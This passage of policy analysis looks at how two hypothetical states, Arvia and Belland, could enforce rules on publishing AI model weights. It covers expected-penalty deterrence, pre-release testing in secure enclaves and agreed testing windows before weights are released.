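Even a late check can deter a government from cheating. Suppose that letting the company publish is worth 10 to Arvia, in customers and influence, and that Belland would impose a penalty worth 15. With so many possible testers, the chance that somebody exposes a dangerous published model might be 90%. The expected penalty is then 13.5, so Arvia does better by obeying. If Arvia could secretly break a rule for the same gain, with only a 30% chance of exposure, the expected penalty would be 4.5 and it would cheat. Deterring that would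 take a penalty of more than 33. Moderate penalties could therefore be enough to enforce rules about published models, because violations are so likely to be exposed.

This works only if Belland would impose the penalty, and it does nothing about honest mistakes. The company in the example thought its model was safe. A heavy penalty would give it a reason to test harder, but might also give it a reason to keep quiet about problems it found after release.

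A better remedy is to run the same check before the weights are public. Arvia could submit the model to a secure enclave or a neutral site, where it would undergo Belland's tests and an agreed amount of retraining, and publish the weights only if the model passed.

The two states could also have models tested before their weights are released, which is simpler and needs no special hardware. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in the 11 days between its launch as a hosted service and the release of its weights. An agreement could require such a delay and require the developer to switch off its filters for the rival's testers. Belland would face the other usual limits of hosted access, but it could object while the company could still withhold the weights.

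Belland might also object for the wrong reasons, for instance to delay a competitor's product. The states could reduce this risk by agreeing on the tests in advance and setting a deadline, after which the company could publish unless Belland had shown a score above the limit. Belland could keep testing after the release, using any method that the weights allow. If it then raised the score to 13, nobody could recall that model, but the two states could add Belland's method to the test that the next model has to pass.
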